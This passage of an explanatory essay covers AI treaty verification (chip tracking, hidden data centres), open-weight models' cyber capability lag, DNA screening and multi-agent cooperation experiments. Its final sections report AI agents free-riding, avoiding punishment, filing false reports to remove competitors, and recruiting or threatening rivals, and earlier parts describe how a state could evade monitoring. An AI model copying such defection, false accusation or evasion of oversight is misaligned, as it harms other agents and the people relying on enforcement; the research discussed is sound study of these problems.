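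Their argument assumes that the honest side has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how that time shrinks during a pause. In his example, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their models but keep accumulating chips, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumes two years into the pause, it has far more chips and needs only 5.7 months.

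The leader must discover the breach and react within that time, so it has to pay for closer and closer monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan compares these figures with Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. That pause would last almost twice as long as his best case. He calls his numbers illustrative, and the exact months deserve little weight, but any pause during which both sides keep buying chips will face rising monitoring costs. Limiting the purchases as well would slow that rise, at considerable cost to companies that want chips for permitted uses.

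### Chips that nobody can find

The plans for tracking chips would have to work much better than export controls have. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions through third countries and front companies. These controls are an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work, because China never agreed to them and so its officials had little reason to stop the trade. A government that had signed an agreement could be asked to police its own importers.

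Honest governments also don't know where many AI chips are, because they never tried to track them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could identify most of the remaining owners, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in ordinary data centres. But an agreement would have to begin with a complete inventory, and a government that wanted a secret reserve could set chips aside before signing.

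It could also report later that some chips had been lost or destroyed. Aarne and Petrie call this the missing chips problem. They suggest chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence, so that a missing chip would become useless whether it was lost or hidden.

Satellites can find large data centres. One with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searches satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a government actively hides it. *Could Underwater Data Centers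 Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed as a hiding place, though it is unclear whether anyone could build there on the scale frontier training requires.

A hidden site matters more when the agreement sets a low limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set ceilings on training that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations, but only about a month to reach 10²⁵. A high ceiling is therefore much easier to enforce through verification than a low one.

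Better algorithms lower the ceiling because they let developers get the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little more than four years, and the hidden site could train it in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remain more reliable as the ceiling falls.

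Insiders may reveal what satellites miss, as Pasechnik did. But Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed tens of thousands of people and still kept its secret for fifteen years, and a small data centre needs far fewer staff. A modern government could protect and reward informants better than anyone could in the Soviet Union, though Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

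### What could be verified now

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Governments could already use electricity meters and cloud companies' billing records. Programs that analyse power use and network traffic have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, but in data centres where nobody was trying to disguise it. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's internal software might falsify the counts.

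The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals needs most are the least developed. By an estimate Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant counter inside the chip, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If they began now, it would be widespread enough between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks the devices could be breakable as long as any tampering left a trace, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. The scheme is possible because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few companies, and he worries more that this concentration may not last as long as the development takes.

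Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about an early agreement. They think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. Most of the methods they review need years of research first, but an early agreement could use cruder ones. Inspectors could live at the data centres, monitor them with cameras and power meters, and switch off any chips whose use they could not check. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort for known chips.

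Such an agreement would be expensive and intrusive. It would suit governments frightened enough to stop some kinds of training altogether, but would be much less attractive to those that wanted their companies to continue most of their work in private. Better devices would mainly make verification cheap and discreet enough for the second group. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around such devices until researchers have tested them much more thoroughly. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need less preparation.

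### The dialogue between the United States and China

The U.S. and Chinese governments, which would matter most to such an agreement, both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls it AI.

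Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

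The most specific result of the talks was spoken: Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The word "major" also leaves room for drones that pick their own targets, which diplomats were discussing in Geneva that same week.

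The announced terms do not limit what either country may train, require either to declare its chips, or let anyone inspect them. The incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents truthfully. A government hiding a forbidden project has the strongest reason not to do so. Soviet officials, for example, kept to the story about tainted meat for thirteen years.

Meanwhile, rivalry over chips is getting worse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely. Bessent said the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition for supremacy. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

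## Models that anyone can download

Inspectors who monitor chips can detect a large training run, but not what someone later does with the finished model on a rented server. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into it. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor requests, ban a user, repair a failed safeguard or withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Copies stay on private computers whatever the developer or a court decides or a later treaty requires. European law puts duties on the provider, but it cannot remove those copies.

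Once a model's weights are public, any single user can undermine safety. A safety norm is therefore most likely to work before release, as a rule that developers do not publish the weights of models with a dangerous capability. One capable developer can defeat this rule by publishing anyway, so the rule's value depends on how soon a developer that rejects it catches up with the leaders.

### How far open models trail the leaders

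Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Their test is lenient, because they resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The lag would be six months if the open model had to score higher outright.

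Open models may be further behind the leading closed models than public benchmarks show. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of that difference may come from outside hosting services that run the open models badly.

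*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests frontier models. It tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as a closed model nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

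The simulated network has no active defenders, and AISI treats the result from it as the weaker evidence because AISI has few such networks. AISI's figures cover only cyber skills. It also warned that open models might not reproduce the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

Newer estimates of the gap are mixed. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found no sign in Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, that the gap in cyber skills was closing further. On general capability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. He counts from public releases, so the leading companies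 may have reached those scores earlier in private.

### What 143 days bought

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it only to selected organizations and warned that such abilities would soon spread to less careful actors. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model had become better at finding flaws than Z.ai had planned, and that the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the weights. Z.ai published them on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

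Anthropic then ran its own test on a set of flaws in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. Lee and Barry's broader index suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up, since a lag of six or seven months puts it level with the leading models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 also trailed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% at turning flaws into attacks, according to Z.ai's own figures in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

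Z.ai declined to follow a practice that Anthropic had adopted on its own and that no shared rule required. It openly argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software need strong defensive tools as much as the large organizations on Anthropic's list. Because of the danger, it delayed the release by two weeks and promised to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. But it cannot enforce that restriction on a copy that somebody has downloaded and altered.

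If only the leaders comply, a rule against releasing a dangerous capability delays its spread by roughly the time others take to catch up, but does not prevent it. Even if every American company had followed Anthropic's example perfectly, anyone could still have downloaded a model close to Mythos Preview by the end of August. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had urged organizations to prepare, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that it was already too late to contain the capability. That conclusion was a little early, because GLM-5.3's weights were still two months away and defenders with access to Mythos Preview could use that time to find and repair flaws.

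### What would lengthen or shorten the lag

Better protection of weights against theft and limits on the chips that followers can buy would lengthen the lag. The leaders can also give followers less material for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, was so far behind on cyberattacks. This is plausible because a company that withholds its best cyber model from the public leaves others few of that model's answers to train on.

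A pause by the leading developers would shorten their lead. If Anthropic starts training six weeks late and its followers carry on, they gain up to six weeks, though less if they depend on distilling its models. Improvements in training also shorten the lead, and they can be hard for outsiders to detect. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. Z.ai reports that the score for turning flaws into attacks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A treaty that limited only the size of the first stage of training would not have restricted that further training.

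An American ban on publishing weights would not currently delay the best open model, because that model is Chinese and about three months ahead of Amazon's. A ban could matter if American companies took the lead among open models, as Meta once did.

Hardware adds another delay for some users. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, more than home computers usually have, although anyone with money can rent a larger machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. Criminals with a budget therefore get a capability some months before amateurs using home computers do.

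### The case for publishing weights

People have good reasons to want these models. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a supplier. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work. Open models are also cheap. AISI's long test on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. No supplier can change or withdraw a model that a customer runs for itself, so although a dangerous release is irreversible, customers can depend on a harmless one. The customers who lost Anthropic's latest models to export controls in June would have kept them if they had downloaded copies.

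Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

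The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected more incidents of the existing kinds rather than a new kind of danger, and more than a month after Z.ai's release he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called Black October. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because reported flaws can be fixed. His stronger argument is that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in a successful attack.

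These benefits are a strong argument against a general ban on open weights, but a weaker one for publishing the few models that have a specific dangerous skill, since hospitals and most researchers could use a slightly older model instead. Someone would still need to apply a rule limited to those few models, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk so far does not cover open models.

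### Planning for the defectors

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks that governments should stop expecting to keep dangerous capabilities indefinitely from people who would misuse them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she observes that the first model to reach a given level is very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to control a growing number of people who need less and less equipment. She recommends using the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. The leaders' restraint still matters in her scheme, because it lets everyone else see what is coming and gives them time to prepare.

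*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. It divides the measures into avoiding harmful use, defending against it, and remedying its effects. Prosecuting attackers would help avoid attacks on a hospital's computers, fixing software flaws would defend against them, and backups would let doctors keep working if an attack succeeded. None of these measures requires the developer of the attacker's model to cooperate. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, which they expect to become less practical as more developers appear.

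How much a buffer helps depends on how quickly organizations repair their vulnerable systems. If they repair half of the remaining systems every 180 days, they will have repaired about 42% after 143 days. If they repair half every 60 days, they will have repaired about 81% in the same period. Halving the repair time has the same effect as doubling the buffer, and it doesn't require an agreement with Z.ai.

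Repairs also have to reach users faster than before. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The browser's makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

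### Checking orders for DNA

Biological weapons are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because the human body can't be updated the way software can. But a person who gets dangerous advice from a model still has to make something physical, and one place to stop him is the company that sells the materials. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for buying anything suspicious. This screening works the same way whichever model gave the advice, and whether or not the model's developer agreed to a safety norm.

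Screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised policy within 90 days, but the government missed the deadline. By Thanksgiving 2026, according to Mowshowitz, the United States had a national policy on screening. That policy adds more if it binds every supplier than if it only sets a condition on federal funding, as in 2024, because such a condition does not cover buyers who use their own money. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a biotechnology law.

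The screening of DNA orders has considerable gaps. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the material. Some laboratories now own machines that make DNA, so they don't need a supplier. A team led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software did not detect them. The software's makers improved it, but it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

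A buyer can also evade screening by finding one careless supplier, perhaps in a country without rules. Screening therefore moves the problem of defection from AI developers to DNA suppliers. That is still progress, because the suppliers are companies with addresses and licences, they gain little from selling to a terrorist, and an inspector can test them with a false order. A buyer who finds a careless supplier also needs the skill to use what he bought.

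### When one defector is one too many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that none of this would be enough for some technologies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. To illustrate, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials.

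He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody condemns, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

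The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a million people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 63% a year. If police stopped 99% of them, the chance would fall to about 1% a year, or 39% over fifty years. Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology would need a global authority that no state could defy and extremely effective preventive policing, which could mean watching everybody all the time. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that such surveillance would be wise on balance, and he discusses at length how a government could abuse it.

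One objection is that nobody has shown that the urn contains a technology as dangerous as the one in Bostrom's example, where a single person can act alone and unnoticed and no defence works. GLM-5.3 is far from that dangerous, because attacks on software take several steps and victims can repair their systems. An engineered pathogen comes closer, but making one takes skill, materials and time, and vaccines and protective equipment can limit the damage. These differences show only that the danger may be smaller than in Bostrom's example, and past luck is poor evidence about what remains in the urn.

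His remedy also requires cooperation, and the problem exists because cooperation is missing. Every state would have to accept the surveillance, because any state that refused could shelter the person the system is meant to catch. Even if every state accepted it, those running it could break the rules, as the government did in Asimov's story about the weakened First Law. A resulting worldwide tyranny might last as long as the damage from the catastrophe that the surveillance was meant to prevent. Toner makes a milder version of this objection when she calls adaptation less authoritarian than nonproliferation.

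Governments also have options between adaptation and watching everybody. Where a single misuse could kill millions, a buffer of a few months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against an unknown disease. Governments therefore have reason to forbid the release of a model that could help someone create such a disease, even if the ban only delays access to that ability. They can use the delay to set up controls on the laboratories, machines and suppliers that a person would need to make a pathogen, which are far fewer than the people who can download a model.

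## AI agents that break a shared rule

Most of the defectors so far have been companies and governments. An AI agent, a program in which a language model acts on its own to pursue a goal, can also defect, as the lost robot did in Asimov's story. When many agents work alongside each other, the damage depends partly on whether the others copy the defector, punish it or keep complying. Researchers study this mainly with games that economists first designed for people.

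### What people do when they can punish

A public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, which they can later exchange for money. Each player can keep the tokens or put some of them into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including any who put in nothing. A contributed token is therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it.

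If all four contribute their 20 tokens, each ends up with 32. If one keeps his 20 while the others contribute theirs, everyone gets 24 from the project, so he ends up with 44 and the others with 24. If nobody contributes, each has 20.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999, published as a journal article in 2000), Fehr and Gächter used these numbers in an experiment with 112 students. Each student played ten rounds of the plain game and ten rounds with punishment. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce another player's earnings. One punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round and cost the punisher one token. Further points cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points.

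In the example above, one punishment point from each of the three contributors would leave the free rider with 30.8 tokens, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. But the punishers get nothing back in that round for the tokens they spend. If all the players cared only about money, nobody would punish free riders.

The students punished anyway. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

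| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Groups reshuffled each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of the students contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended, so the threat alone had an effect. Students also punished in proportion to how far a player's contribution fell below the others' average. In the groups that stayed together, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than that average lost about two thirds of his earnings. Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiments confirmed that contributions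 hold up when players can punish, according to *The public goods game with punishment*.

Fehr and Gächter think that many people are conditional compliers. In the game without punishment, a conditional complier can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts everyone who is still contributing. A selfish minority can therefore lead a willing majority to contribute less. Punishment lets the others target only the free rider. In a theoretical model that Fehr developed with Klaus Schmidt, even a minority of players willing to punish can keep the whole group contributing.

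The punishment worked under very favourable conditions, because every player knew exactly what the others had contributed and nobody could escape by leaving the group.

### Groups of identical models

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, AI agents shared a natural resource such as a fishery, and smaller models usually exhausted it. The agents could not spend their own resources on enforcing restraint. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added that option, following an experiment that economists had run with people in 2006.

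Seven agents, all running the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, each agent could spend up to 20 further tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent gave another agent one token as a reward or took three away as a punishment.

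The agents could not talk to each other, and their names changed every round. The prompts explained the rules but did not give the agents a goal. Without sanctions, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all of them contributed everything and 40 if none contributed anything.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | almost none (final rounds) |
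| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

OpenAI trained the o1 and o3 models to work through a problem step by step before answering. All of these reasoning models contributed less on average than the four conventional models. In o1-mini's groups, contributions fell to zero over time. One o1-mini agent wrote that others had been giving about 10 tokens, that the group without sanctions could not make them give more, and that it would therefore maximize its own payoff by contributing nothing.

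The paper's title overstates the case against reasoning. The more reasoning o3-mini did, the more it contributed on average, although its behaviour was also unstable at the highest setting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of that setting and one of o1-preview. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in how the company trained them may partly explain the result. OpenAI's conventional models did much better, which is some evidence against that explanation. The models tested are also old now, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

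People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Every model did the reverse, and Llama's agents gave about 17 rewards for each punishment. This was enough in groups with no free riders. Because all seven agents ran the same model, the experiment could not show how Llama's agents would respond to a few persistent free riders in their group.

Punishment did not solve the problem in the groups that did have free riders. Agents running o1-mini chose the group without sanctions, where no one could punish them, 72% of the time. At its highest setting, o3-mini punished almost as often as it rewarded and earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have had if no agent had contributed or punished. The punishments probably caused this loss, since each one destroys one of the punisher's tokens and three of the target's.

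### Safety dilemmas turned into games

A model that hoards tokens might still be careful when lives are at stake. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,535 invented scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went through 1,612 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm, and picked out the 604 that involve several actors whose choices affect each other. It matched each of these with one or more of six simple two-player games, wrote a scenario for each match, and then discarded scenarios that were unrealistic or did not fit the game.

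In one story, the defence minister of a mid-sized country must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same decision. The story describes the consequences in words, but each outcome also has a numerical value for each side, following the prisoner's dilemma. The best outcome is the one with the highest total. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose faster deployment.

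Fifteen models each played both sides of every game once, without communicating. On average they reached the best outcome in 61% of the games. They did so in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the stag hunts. The table gives the figures for some of the models.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
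| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash usually defected in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the stag hunt, which fits the payoffs. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated less in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. Assurance that the other side will cooperate could in principle prevent their failures to cooperate in the stag hunt.

These figures come from models playing against themselves. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average fell by six percentage points, which mainly hurt the most cooperative models. Each game lasted one round, so the cooperative models could not adapt to a defector or punish it.

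The wording of a scenario changed the results considerably. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve), adding the numerical payoffs to the story reduced the share of best outcomes by almost 11 percentage points on average. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for several models and hardly changed for others. When given only the payoffs, without the story, models defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

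This is a reason to be cautious about the public goods experiment, which also presented the choice in tokens and multipliers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested Llama and o1-mini on a version told as a story and found much the same contrast between them. But a game without a story may make some models look more selfish than they would be in real work.

Cobben and colleagues then tested six models on the scenarios with one of five arrangements added. The players could exchange messages, sign a contract, sign a contract with penalties, pay each other for certain choices, or receive private recommendations from a trusted mediator. All five arrangements helped on average. The mediator helped most, raising the share of best outcomes from 62% to 93%, while contracts without penalties raised it by only three percentage points.

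In Chicken, messages and contracts led to more crashes, in which neither side gives way. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Once a model read that the other side would swerve, it often drove straight on. A player who is assured that the other side will be careful has more reason to be careful in a stag hunt, but more reason to take advantage in Chicken. A company that learns its rival has agreed to hold back a dangerous product could respond either way, depending on its payoffs.

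These arrangements existed only as extra text in a prompt. The models read that a mediator was trustworthy or that a penalty would follow, and they had no reason to doubt it. Outside the experiment, somebody has to run the mediation and work out who broke the agreement.

### False accusations

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, left part of the enforcement to the agents themselves. In three simulations, agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users, or fished in a shared lake. They had to follow rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code for responsible fishing, and they could report each other for violations. An agent removed from the simulation stopped earning.

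Half the agents in each simulation were meant to comply and half were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad actors by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, none of it related to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They made others with prompts ranging from an order to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse the reports.

At first, any report got the accused agent removed immediately. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the rules much more often than the compliant ones. They also filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, compliant agents disappeared almost as fast as violators. Some of the bad actors explicitly mentioned in their written reasoning that they could use reports to get rid of competitors, and a few sent messages to recruit other agents for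 this or to threaten rivals.

In the fishing simulation, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most from the removal of one that takes too many fish. So even defectors can help enforce a norm when other defectors' violations hurt them. However, agents ordered to win at all costs accused others indiscriminately, and the fishing simulation collapsed within three rounds.

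Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. The simplest was to have a small language model check each report and remove the accused only if it confirmed a violation. A stricter version also removed the reporter if the check did not confirm one.

The other two mechanisms give each agent a reliability score based on its record. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f, its reliability is

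(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused, and the checker examines the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check. After one false report, the agent's reliability drops to 1/2, so its next report needs support from another agent to start a check.

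An agent could keep an acceptable reliability score by mixing true reports with false ones. The last mechanism prevents this by making each false report count more than the one before. It replaces f, the number of false reports, with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets the severity of the penalty. An agent with ten true and ten false reports has a reliability of 52% under the first formula, but about 7% under this one with k = 3.

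The table compares how well the mechanisms removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Marketing, trained bad actors | Chatbots, trained bad actors | Fishing, trained bad actors | Marketing, told to misuse reports | Chatbots, told to misuse reports | Fishing, told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
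| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reliability scores with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing agents that make false reports works very well when bad actors flood the system with accusations, because they expose themselves. When false reports are less frequent, removal does more harm, because it also removes compliant agents that make honest mistakes or whose true reports the checker wrongly rejects. In the chatbot simulation with trained bad actors, removal did worse than chance. Reliability scores with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad actor that Ye and Steinhardt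 tested, so they are the safer choice for a designer who does not know what kind of bad actor to expect.

Half the agents in these populations violate the rules, so they can't show what a small minority of violators would do. With that split, an accused agent has an even chance of being guilty before anyone looks at the evidence. If only one agent in twenty were a violator, false reports could do proportionally more damage, because almost any agent a bad actor accused would be innocent. But there would also be fewer bad actors to file them.

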